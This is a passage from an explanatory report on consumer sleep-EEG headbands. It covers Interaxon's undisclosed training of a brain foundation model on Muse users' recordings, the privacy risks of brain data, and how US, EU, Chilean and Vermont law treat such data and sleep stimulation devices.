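| Muse recordings used for training, according to *Science* | About 50,000 |
| All Muse recordings by June 2025, according to the company | 16.7 million |

Muse said its collection came from more than 16 million sessions. These average about an hour each, so the collection must mix short meditations with whole nights of sleep.

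Muse headbands measure pulse, movement and blood flow in the brain as well as brain waves, according to a talk by Muse staff listed by Microsoft. A device that plays sounds can also store the brain's response to each one, so a year of use would show in detail which sounds affect a particular sleeper.

### What sleep EEG can reveal

A night-time brain recording can reveal some information about a person without any AI. Sleep changes with age, so a recording gives a rough idea of how old someone is. Many antidepressants reduce REM sleep, and common sleeping pills change the balance of slow and fast brain waves. A sudden change from one week to the next could therefore suggest that someone has started a new medicine, though illness or stress might also explain it.

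Consumer EEG can also show how alert, tired or anxious someone is, according to Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People's Privacy?* Evidence about disease comes mostly from clinical recordings. Hanley and colleagues report that BrainWave learned to detect early Alzheimer's disease from only five labelled examples and ADHD in children from fewer than ten. But accuracy can vary a lot between groups. In one study, programs that detect Parkinson's disease from EEG were 81% accurate for men and 64% accurate for women. An insurer or employer that relied on such a program would wrongly label many healthy people as ill, so even false inferences could do harm.

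Brain signals may identify people even after companies remove their names, which is the usual response to privacy concerns. Tech Times UK's *Muse Users' Brain Data Was Used To Train AI* (2026) cites a 2018 Korean experiment that identified 17 people from EEG recorded at rest with an average accuracy of 88.4%, compared with about 6% for guessing.

Picking one person out of 17 is much easier than picking one out of all a company's customers. Suppose a program wrongly matches two different people once in every 1,000 comparisons. If it searched 100,000 customers for one person, it would return about 100 false matches and at most one true one. Knowing the person's age or usual bedtime would shorten the list, and hundreds of nights of recordings per person might make matching more accurate. But the volunteers in the Korean experiment were awake, and Tech Times UK points out that Muse has fewer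 electrodes than clinical equipment. Nobody has shown that an outsider could identify Muse users from their recordings.

An outsider would also need a second recording with a name attached. The company that sold the headband already has one for every customer. Hanley and colleagues imagine a company that trains a model on its customers' recordings together with a public archive of recordings from epilepsy patients, with the names removed. The company might work out that a particular customer is in the archive and so probably has epilepsy. Researchers call this a membership inference attack. Such attacks have worked on programs that classify EEG and on models trained on brain scans, but nobody has yet demonstrated one on a general brain model.

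### General models of the brain

Until recently, AI developers could make only limited use of old sleep recordings. To train a program to detect seizures, someone had to label the seizures in each recording by hand. *Foundation and Large-Scale AI Models in Neuroscience* (2025) calls the shortage of labelled recordings a major bottleneck.

A brain foundation model avoids this problem in two stages.

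1. Developers hide short stretches of many recordings, and the model learns to fill them in from what came before and after. Nobody has to label anything.
2. Developers then adapt the model to a particular task, such as sleep staging or detecting a disease, with a small number of labelled examples.

The first stage can use almost any recording, and results so far have improved with more data, which gives companies a reason to keep every night's recordings. The models could also help the people who wear the devices. Hanley and colleagues say the models are better than older programs at separating brain activity from movement, which is a serious problem in headband recordings.

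### The *Science* investigation

*Science* and the Pulitzer Center's AI Accountability Network found that consumer companies hold tens of millions of hours of EEG, and that several were using it to build brain foundation models that their privacy policies did not at first mention. *Muse sleep band users weren’t told their brain data was training AI* (Bradbury, 2026) says the investigation took a year, and *Wearable sleep trackers are using your brainwaves to train AI models* (Tom's Hardware) reports the collaboration between *Science* and the network.

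In the best-documented case, Muse's maker, Interaxon, removed names and email addresses from about 50,000 hours of recordings before training its model. When *Science* asked about this, the chief marketing officer, Nadia Kumentas, accepted that the company should have told users. "We agree users should be explicitly informed," the company said. Its privacy policy now says that it uses de-identified data to train machine-learning models.

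In a June 2025 press release, Interaxon announced that more than a billion minutes of users' brain activity "underpins" its Foundational Brain Model. But customers would expect to find this information in a privacy policy, and few of them read press releases. The figure of 50,000 hours is only 0.3% of a billion minutes. The larger figure may cover all the data the company had collected, or the two figures may refer to different models.

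At least two other companies have trained such models. Hanley and colleagues report that Emotiv, which sells EEG headsets, trained its model on recordings from its own devices and a public archive from Temple University Hospital. Neurosity, a start-up, released a model trained on the same archive and probably some data from its own device.

*Science* also reviewed 57 companies that collect brain data. Only six explicitly said they would not sell it. More than two-thirds allowed the data to pass to a new owner if the company was sold. Eleven had a privacy policy that covered only visitors to their website, and four had no policy at all, so about a quarter told customers nothing about their brain recordings. These figures don't show how many companies actually sell the data.

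*Safeguarding Brain Data* (Genser, Damianos and Yuste, 2024), an earlier survey, found similar problems. It reviewed 30 consumer companies for the Neurorights Foundation, which campaigns for legal protection of brain data. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, 29 of the 30 appeared to allow access to customers' neural data with no meaningful limits. The two surveys asked different questions about different companies, so they can't show whether practices have improved. The clearest change is Interaxon's new policy, which came only after reporters asked.

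The new policy doesn't undo the earlier training. Interaxon could delete a customer's recordings, but Bradbury notes that removing their influence from a finished model is extremely difficult.

### Whether brain data needs its own rules for training

Hanley and her colleagues at Duke University, including the law professor Nita Farahany, argue that training AI on brain data needs its own governance.

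1. Brain recordings come from people's bodies, and doctors and researchers have traditionally collected them under strict rules. People therefore expect more protection for them than for text or photographs.
2. The need for labels used to limit what anyone could do with a recording. Seizure data led to seizure detectors.
3. Foundation models remove that limit. A company could adapt a model trained on medical recordings to monitor employees' stress.
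4. Legal protections depend on who holds the data, and they lapse when the data moves somewhere else.
5. Rules should therefore apply to the training itself.

The third and fourth steps are convincing. The first is weaker for headbands, because customers bought a device and never joined a study. They may still expect privacy, but for the same reasons they expect it for other health data. Singling out brain data also leaves a gap, since a watch can estimate sleep stages from heart rate and movement. Farahany herself has argued for a wider category. *Beyond neural data* (Magee, Ienca and Farahany, 2024) uses the term "cognitive biometrics" for data that wearable devices process to reveal people's mental states.

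Hanley and colleagues also propose safeguards that developers could adopt now. The Muse case is a useful test of them.

Clearer consent rules would require companies to say that they may use recordings to train a general model, and that others may adapt the model for unrelated or commercial purposes. This would have corrected Interaxon's omission. But disclosure alone doesn't give people a choice, and a customer who has already paid for a headband may feel unable to refuse. It would be better to have a separate switch for AI training, off by default and with no effect on how the headband works.

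Developers would not train on old recordings collected under terms written without this kind of training in mind, unless they got new permission or had a "robust justification". Interaxon would have had to ask its existing users for new permission. The exception for a "robust justification" is weak because almost any company could claim that better sleep tracking justifies the training.

When a developer combines several sets of recordings, one option is to apply the strictest conditions to all of them. This rule is simple and protects patients who agreed only to medical research. However, one small archive with strict conditions could make a useful medical model impossible to sell, so developers would have a reason to leave such archives out.

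Developers would test whether outsiders can extract recordings from a model or find out whose data it contains, and would restrict access if they couldn't rule this out. These tests can only cover known attacks, and they don't stop the company itself from studying its customers.

To check for bias, developers would report how well a model works for different groups. These checks are badly needed for headbands, because they often stage sleep less accurately in older people. But a company would have to collect more sensitive data to run the checks, by asking users about their age and health.

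**Shared benefits.** Hanley and colleagues oppose paying individuals by default because payment could push poorer people to sell data they would rather keep private. They prefer benefits for whole communities, such as cheaper access. This makes sense for a hospital archive but is less persuasive for headband customers, who pay for the device and a subscription while the company gets a valuable training set for free.

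All of these proposals are voluntary. Interaxon had failed to take the easiest step, mentioning the training in its privacy policy, so companies seem unlikely to adopt the more expensive ones without a law.

### What the law would have required

Four US states have added neural data to their privacy laws. The table shows how these laws, and several others, would have affected a company that wanted to train a model on its customers' night-time brain recordings.

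| Law | What a headband company would have to do | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| California (in force since 2025) | Tell users what it collects and why, delete recordings on request and let users limit some uses | Doesn't require adults' consent in advance |
| Colorado (2024) | Get consent first | Covers neural data only if the company uses it, or means to use it, to identify people |
| Montana (October 2025) | Get express consent, and separate consent for uses beyond the main service | Came after Muse announced its model |
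| Connecticut (July 2026) | Get consent first | Also came after the announcement |
| US FTC Act | Avoid misleading or unfair practices | Doesn't require a privacy policy or a right to delete data |
| US health-privacy law (HIPAA) | Usually nothing | Covers doctors, hospitals and insurers, not most gadget makers |
| European Union data protection law (GDPR) | State the purpose and, if the recordings count as health data, usually get explicit consent | The status of brain signals from wellness products is unsettled |
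| Chile's constitution | Get express consent before using recordings for research | One ruling, about one person |

When Muse announced its model in June 2025, only the California and Colorado laws were in force. Colorado's law covers neural data only when it is used to identify someone, so it may not apply to a sleep headband that reads EEG to track sleep stages. The company might still need consent in Colorado if the recordings revealed a health condition, which the state protects separately.

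The laws in California, Colorado and Connecticut exempt data that a company can't reasonably link to a person, if the company promises not to try. Deleting names and email addresses from the recordings may not be enough to qualify, particularly if the company can still connect each recording to an account. European law is stricter, because it treats recordings as personal data for as long as someone can reasonably trace them to a person.

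Hanley and colleagues add that it isn't clear whether each state law covers conclusions drawn from brain signals or only the signals themselves. If a law covered only the signals, a company might have to protect a night's EEG recording but not a note that the customer probably has Parkinson's disease. The laws also mostly leave out hospital archives and public research data.

HIPAA leaves a similar gap. If a patient gives a clinic a copy of their headband recordings, the clinic has to protect its copy, but the law generally doesn't cover the copy on the manufacturer's server.

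The FTC Act is the remaining option at the federal level. The four companies without a privacy policy would not violate it just by lacking one. Interaxon's silence about AI training could count as deceptive, but the FTC would have to prove that it was. Three senators have asked the agency to investigate how companies handle and sell brain data, according to ZME Science's *your brain data for sale*.

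Congress has also considered the Management of Individuals' Neural Data (MIND) Act, introduced in 2025. It is broader than most of the state laws because it includes other measurements of the body or behaviour that can reveal mental states, so it could cover a watch as well as a headband. The bill would mainly require the FTC to study the subject and recommend rules, so Interaxon would not have had to change anything straight away if it had passed. By May 2026 it had not advanced, and Davis Wright Tremaine doubted that it would in an election year.

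In the European Union, brain signals could count as health or biometric data, both of which have extra protection. But Open Forum's *Your brain for sale* notes that it is often unclear how the law treats wellness products. The biometric category fits poorly because it applies only when a company uses the data to identify people. The health category is more plausible for a headband that measures sleep problems.

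The strongest precedent comes from Chile, which added protection for mental integrity to its constitution in 2021. Guido Girardi, a former senator, had tried an Emotiv headset, and the company kept his recordings for research. SmarterArticles' *The Last Privacy Frontier* reports that in August 2023 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Emotiv had violated his rights by keeping the recordings for research without proper consent, and ordered it to delete his data. By the same reasoning, a sleep-headband company in Chile would need a customer's consent to use their overnight recordings for research, which would probably include training a brain model. But the order concerned stored recordings, so it doesn't settle what a company must do about a model already trained on them.

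## Regulation of sleep stimulation devices

The United States and the European Union regulate sleep stimulation devices mainly according to what the seller claims and what kind of energy the device uses. These factors largely determine whether a company may sell a device and how much it must prove first, while separate privacy laws govern what the device records. Both systems place few checks on a headband that plays sounds for "better sleep" but strict checks on one that sends current through the head. Their rules differ most on ultrasound.

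### How the FDA decides whether to act

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. By law, these include any instrument intended to treat disease or "to affect the structure or any function of the body". A headband designed to enlarge slow brain waves probably meets this definition even if its maker never mentions an illness.

However, the FDA doesn't enforce its device rules against every such product. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), guidance that replaced a 2019 version in January, sets two conditions for leaving a product alone:

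1. The maker intends it only for general wellness.
2. It poses a low risk to users and other people.

If a product meets both conditions, the FDA doesn't intend to check whether it is legally a device or whether the maker follows the rules on registration, review before sale, labelling, manufacturing quality and injury reporting.

Wellness apps are more firmly protected from FDA regulation than headbands. In 2016, Congress excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease from the legal definition of a device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) explains that for hardware, the FDA only chooses not to enforce the rules. The agency could therefore change its policy on headbands by itself, but bringing wellness apps back under device law would generally require Congress to act.

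### Claims that count as wellness

The FDA's list of wellness uses includes sleep management, relaxation and mental acuity, and the agency also accepts claims to "enhance learning capacity". A company can therefore advertise better sleep and learning without first showing the FDA evidence of either, although its advertisements must not mislead people. The table applies the guidance to some invented claims for a sound headband.

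| Claim | Probably a wellness claim? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Supports deeper sleep" | Yes | It concerns sleep and mentions no disease |
| "Improves your capacity to learn" | Yes | The FDA lists learning capacity |
| "Tracks your sleep, which, as part of a healthy lifestyle, may help you live well with anxiety" | Yes | It closely follows one of the FDA's own examples |
| "Treats insomnia" | No | It promises to treat a disorder |
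| "Clinical-grade sleep staging" | No | The FDA rules out claims of clinical grade or accuracy |
| "Your readings suggest sleep apnoea" | No | It names a disease |

A sleep tracker can make the claim about anxiety, but the claim would be harder to defend for a device that plays timed clicks. The FDA allows wellness products to mention a disease only where experts generally accept that a healthy choice helps with it. Experts accept this about getting enough sleep, but probably not about listening to clicks.

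A wellness headband is allowed to display a message suggesting that the user see a health professional, but the message can't name a condition or call a reading abnormal. This rule stops companies from diagnosing people with unproven software, though a user with signs of sleep apnoea might ignore a message this vague.

In 2026, the FDA also added conditions for products that estimate measurements such as blood pressure or heart rate. These products can't display values that resemble clinical ones unless someone has validated the values. The FDA could apply this condition to headbands that report minutes of N3 sleep, which look much like a sleep laboratory's results, but it is unclear whether it will. In one of its examples, a wristband reports hours slept, sleep quality and blood pressure, and the FDA asks for validation only of the blood pressure.

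### Why sound passes the risk test more easily than current

A product fails the FDA's risk test if it pierces the skin, if a surgeon has to implant it, or if its technology could endanger people without specific regulatory controls, as lasers can. The FDA also advises companies to consider whether the agency actively regulates products of the same type.

The FDA gives "a neurostimulation product that claims to improve memory" as an example of a product that is not low risk, citing the danger of electrical stimulation. It accepts claims about learning, so a headband that promised to improve memory using sound could still qualify as a wellness product. The FDA includes audio recordings among possible wellness products. It also says that software that plays music to "soothe and relax" people isn't a device, partly because playing music poses no safety risk that needs special controls.

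Unlike a device that only plays music, a closed-loop headband reads the sleeper's brain activity and uses it to time sounds. None of the FDA's examples measures the body and stimulates it in response. The most likely harms, such as extra arousals or a gradual loss of REM sleep, are also less obvious than a laser burn. The guidance doesn't settle whether these harms make a particular headband more than low risk, but the FDA could decide that they do.

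Software that learns from its user is even harder to classify. The Congressional Research Service notes that the FDA's guidance doesn't specifically address products that use AI. A headband might qualify under the guidance when it goes on sale, then learn to play louder sounds. The guidance contains no rule about how much such a product may change before its maker has to reassess the risk.

A buyer could easily mistake the "general wellness" label on the Muse headband for official approval. The FDA warns that a product's inclusion in its general wellness policy doesn't establish that the product is safe or effective. The agency also doesn't enforce its reporting rules for these products, so it may not hear about serious injuries or malfunctions. This removes one of the main ways to find rare harms after a product goes on sale.

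### Electrical devices for insomnia

Companies can sell electrical devices to treat insomnia in the United States once the FDA clears them. The main existing type is the cranial electrotherapy stimulator, which passes a small current through the head, often from clips on the ears. The FDA sorts devices into three classes, with the riskiest in class III. In December 2019, it moved stimulators for insomnia and anxiety from class III to class II and kept those for depression in class III.

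To get a class II stimulator cleared, a company must show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The company must also supply clinical evidence that the device treats insomnia or anxiety, test its electrical safety and software, and warn users about headaches and dizziness.

FDA rules make it hard to sell a headband that delivers electric current as a wellness product, even if the company promises only "better sleep", because the agency already regulates a similar type of device. But people generally use the existing stimulators while awake, so clearance for one of them would provide little evidence about the safety of a device that times its current to slow waves in a sleeping person, who can't feel an electrode coming loose.

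### The consumer-safety agency

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) handles most dangerous household goods in the United States and can seek recalls. Its authority over consumer products generally excludes anything that is legally a medical device, even a wellness headband for which the FDA has chosen not to enforce the device rules.

Sleep headbands could fall into a gap between the CPSC and the FDA. A headband intended to change brain waves probably counts as a medical device, so the CPSC may lack authority over it, and the FDA doesn't plan to examine it as long as it seems low risk. But the two agencies can consult each other about who should act, and other laws give the CPSC power over some medical devices. The FDA's guidance also isn't binding, so the agency could still act against a headband that turned out to be dangerous, once someone noticed the danger.

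### Non-medical brain stimulation in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers products that diagnose or treat illness, so a headband sold to treat insomnia must comply, whatever kind of stimulus it uses. The regulation also covers the products with no medical purpose listed in Annex XVI, including coloured contact lenses, fat-removal equipment and certain brain stimulators.

Until 2022, the EU placed non-medical brain stimulators in class I, the lowest-risk class, because the rules for higher classes applied only to products for therapy or diagnosis. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/2347* moved them to class III, the highest. A notified body, an organisation that EU governments authorise to test products, must now confirm that the device performs as intended and that its maker has removed or reduced the risks as far as possible.

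The Commission justified the change by listing possible side effects, including headaches, anxiety, muscle twitches, seizures and atypical brain development. It added that changes to brain activity can last a long time and that unintended effects may be hard to reverse. The list does not separate the risks of magnetic stimulation from those of electrical stimulation. This matters for sleep devices because currents applied to the scalp act on neurons far more weakly than strong magnetic pulses do.

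### Whether the wording covers sound and ultrasound

A product counts as a brain stimulator under Annex XVI if it meets all of these conditions:

1. Its maker intends it for brain stimulation.
2. It applies electrical currents, or magnetic or electromagnetic fields.
3. These penetrate the skull to change the activity of neurons.

According to guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG, 2023), the regulation covers non-medical products only if they are listed in Annex XVI and fall within the scope of the accompanying safety specifications.

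A headband that plays clicks doesn't meet the second condition, because sound is a pressure wave. The sound also works mainly through hearing, even when the headband sends it through the bone of the forehead. The headband's EEG electrodes only record electrical signals. A sound headband sold for wellness therefore appears to fall outside the device rules, although general EU consumer product safety law still applies.

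Ultrasound comes much closer to meeting the conditions, because it penetrates the skull and a device can use it specifically to change the activity of neurons. But it too is a pressure wave, so it fails the second condition. The Commission mentioned ultrasound in the same regulation as one way of removing fat, which makes it harder to argue that it meant "electromagnetic fields" to include ultrasound for the brain.

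The gap probably wasn't deliberate. The EU wrote the list in 2017, when no known study had examined low-intensity ultrasound as a way to alter sleep. Under the Medical Device Regulation, the Commission can add a group of products to Annex XVI if their features and risks are similar to those of a medical device already on sale, so it could close the gap without a completely new law.

### The dispute over class III

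A neuroscience company that makes brain stimulators complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. According to the Ombudsman's *Proposal for a solution on the decision of the European Commission*, the company argued that the Commission had used old evidence and exaggerated the risks.

Six member states had asked for the change and supplied a list of sources. According to the company, only five of the sources concerned brain stimulation, and four of those dated from 2013 or 2014. The Commission checked that the sources supported the member states' request, but not whether newer research contradicted them. It had invited comments on the draft for four weeks in the summer, without publishing the list of sources. Only four of the 21 responses concerned brain stimulators, and all four were highly critical.

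The Ombudsman concluded that the Commission hadn't done enough to establish whether "new scientific evidence" justified the change, as the law requires. She proposed that the Commission check the latest research and reconsider the classification if necessary. Citeline's *Non-Medical Brain Stimulation Devices* notes that the Commission regularly re-examines the risks of these products, so they may not stay in class III.

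This is a serious criticism of how the Commission made its decision, but it doesn't show that the stimulators are safe. The Ombudsman didn't assess the classification itself. The company was concerned that ethics boards and notified bodies had begun to cite the Commission's list of risks when they reviewed medical products and research. It said it wasn't asking for a lower class for non-medical use.

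### The AI Act and the reform of device law

The EU's AI Act adds duties for makers of "high-risk" systems, who have to manage risks, keep automatic logs and make sure that people can oversee the system. Human oversight is difficult with a sleep device because the user is asleep, so a maker would have to rely on automatic cut-offs or have someone else monitor the device.

Under the EU AI Act, AI in a medical device is generally high-risk if a notified body has to assess the device. This probably includes the software in a class III headband that applies electric current. A wellness headband that uses sound usually wouldn't be high-risk, since device law doesn't cover it. But its software may be high-risk if it infers emotions from brain signals, for example to interrupt a nightmare when the sleeper seems frightened, because the Act separately lists emotion recognition as high-risk.

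None of these duties applies yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that a law postponing them took effect on 27 July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as emotion recognition, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. The same law narrowed the definition of a "safety component", one of the main routes into the high-risk category. Software that only assists users or improves performance no longer automatically counts as a safety component if its failure wouldn't endanger anyone. A company might use this to argue that its timing program only makes stimulation more effective, but that argument would be weak if a fault could leave a current running.

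The 2028 date may also matter less than it seems, because the EU is rewriting its device law. According to the Council of the European Union's June progress report, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), the Commission proposed the changes on 16 December 2025. The Commission wants to limit how far the AI Act applies to medical devices so that makers follow one set of rules, and several member states support this.

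The European Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's text. The full Parliament was aiming to vote in early 2027 and must then agree on a final version with the member states. Until they agree, it is uncertain exactly which AI rules a current headband will have to follow in 2028.

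### Four products under both systems

The table is based on each company making only wellness claims. A product promoted as a treatment for insomnia, PTSD-related nightmares or another disorder would normally count as a medical device in both places.

| Product | United States | EU device law | EU high-risk AI duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headband that times sounds to slow waves | FDA probably leaves it alone | Appears to be outside Annex XVI | Probably none |
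| Headband that sends current through the scalp | Not low risk, so device rules apply | Class III, with a check by a notified body | Probably from 2 August 2028, unless the reform changes this |
| Ultrasound patch for more REM sleep | Probably not low risk, because ultrasound can heat tissue or form bubbles | Appears to be outside Annex XVI | Probably none |
| App that prompts dream themes | Probably not a device | Outside Annex XVI | Probably none, though the ban on harmful manipulation applies |

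The FDA's policy depends on whether a technology could endanger people, so it can cover ultrasound without naming it. Annex XVI lists particular forms of energy, which gives companies a clearer rule but leaves out any form its drafters didn't foresee. The developers of the Texas ultrasound patch hope to treat patients, so their product would need medical device review in both the United States and the EU. The European gap matters more for a company that sells ultrasound devices only to lengthen REM sleep or produce lucid dreams.

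The dream-prompt app faces the fewest rules of the four, although its prompts can cause upsetting dreams and it may wake the user several times. Device regulators look mainly for physical injury. The other legal protections against unwanted dream themes are the laws on manipulation and whatever consent the company chooses to ask for.

### Vermont's law on brain interference

Vermont bases its law on the rights of the person instead of the type of product. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (H. 814, 2026) took effect on 18 May 2026, when the governor signed it. The act recognises six rights, including the privacy of mental and neural data, freedom of thought and freedom from discrimination in the use of neurotechnology.

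The other three rights bear more directly on sleep devices. People have a right to protection from "neurotechnological interventions of the mind" and from unauthorised manipulation of their brain activity. They also have a right to protection from unauthorised changes to mental functions "critical to personality". The third right lets them change their decisions about neurotechnology and choose how to do so. A user could plausibly rely on this right to choose a stop signal at bedtime, such as pulling off the headband, and expect the device to stop when they use it.

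But the act contains no duties for companies, no penalties and no procedure for enforcing the rights. It also doesn't define neurotechnology, so it is unclear whether a sound headband counts. The word "unauthorized" applies to manipulation of brain activity but not to "interventions of the mind". Read literally, the act therefore gives people a right to protection even from interventions they asked for, which lawmakers almost certainly didn't intend.

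The bill that the Vermont General Assembly first considered was also meant to stop devices from bypassing the conscious decisions of people who hadn't consented. That rule would have forced courts to decide whether consent at bedtime covers a whole night, since a sleeping person makes few conscious decisions. Lawmakers left it out of the final act and asked the state's AI advisory council to recommend protections and definitions by 15 January 2027. The act is therefore better understood as a statement of principles that may lead to enforceable rules.

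### International and European advice

Besides addressing marketing during sleep, UNESCO's Recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology calls on governments to protect mental integrity and freedom of thought, and to require clear information and explicit consent. It also advises against using neurotechnology on children and young people except for treatment, because their brains are still developing. By that standard, a doctor could use tones during sleep to treat a child's epilepsy, but parents shouldn't buy a headband to improve a healthy child's marks.

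The Recommendation isn't binding, so a user couldn't sue a headband company just for ignoring it. But UNESCO's constitution requires member states to submit it to their national authorities within a year and to report on what they have done. The Recommendation has even less force in the United States, which announced in July 2025 that it would leave UNESCO at the end of 2026.

*Governing neuro-AI*, the September 2026 statement from the Ethics Advice Mechanism, is also advisory. In it, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies says regulators should look beyond individual devices and the privacy of each person's data to the whole system through which companies collect brain recordings, train models on them and use those models in new products. The group says the rules should be proportionate to what exists now and what could plausibly follow.

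ERA Portal Austria's *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026) lists the group's five recommendations. They include protecting conclusions drawn from brain data as well as the data itself, which would address a weakness in several US state laws. The group also supports developing brain foundation models responsibly and wants Europe to build public expertise in governing them.

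The most useful recommendation for sleep stimulation is a "fitness check" of the EU's existing rules, which could examine why they put devices that apply a weak current to the brain in the strictest class but don't classify those that aim ultrasound at it. The group's wider focus on infrastructure suits problems like Muse's reuse of recordings, but ordinary product safety rules are better for problems like a loose electrode or a sound that wakes someone up.

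### The case for lighter rules

Lighter rules make the most sense for devices that play quiet sounds. Trials so far have reported few serious problems with them, and people already play music and white noise all night without regulatory approval. If every sound headband needed a full medical review, small companies might stop making them, and researchers would lose cheap equipment for studying sleep at home. Buyers who dislike a headband can also stop using it the next morning.

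Strict rules have drawbacks even when the risk is real. The Council's progress report links the EU's current device law to shortages and to the withdrawal of critical medical devices from the market. That evidence concerns devices used in hospitals more than those used at home, but it shows that strict requirements can keep useful products from patients. In May 2026, MedTech Europe, an industry association, was still pressing for AI requirements to become part of device law, so that companies wouldn't have to comply with two sets of rules.

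Uneven rules can also push companies towards less familiar technology. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, found that nearly 65% of consumer neurotechnology companies use EEG, and it gives exemption from medical device rules as one of the reasons. Similarly, a European company could switch from electrical current to ultrasound to avoid class III, although researchers know much less about using ultrasound on sleeping people. This is a prediction, and the cost of ultrasound equipment might deter companies. The possibility is a better reason to tighten the rules on ultrasound than to relax those on current.

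### The case for stricter rules

The Commission told the Ombudsman that non-medical stimulators need particular care because people use them without a health professional. This argument is stronger for devices used during sleep, because the user can't supervise them either. Healthy buyers also have less benefit to weigh against any harm than patients, who may accept some risk for relief from an illness. The benefit to healthy buyers is modest at most, and for timed sounds it is still uncertain.

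Some critics of the Commission's draft pointed out that it would put non-medical stimulators in a higher risk class than the same equipment for medical use. The difference is defensible if a doctor selects the patients and watches for side effects, but less so if the medical version is also meant to be used alone at home overnight.

On the day of the health committee's vote, the TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warned that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. It has a financial interest in such checks because its members are paid to do them. The warning still has some merit for adaptive devices, because a company that tests its own software may not look for harms that its chosen score doesn't measure.

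The case for independent review before sale is strong for devices that use electric current or ultrasound, because a fault can burn skin or damage tissue while the user is asleep. It is much weaker for devices that play a fixed, quiet sound with a firm volume limit. For these, a few lighter requirements would address most of the known problems: reporting injuries to a regulator, keeping a log that users can read, and publishing a comparison with nights of sham stimulation before advertising better memory. A sound headband that changes its own settings should also have an outside check, since a year later it may behave differently from the version that regulators and buyers first saw.
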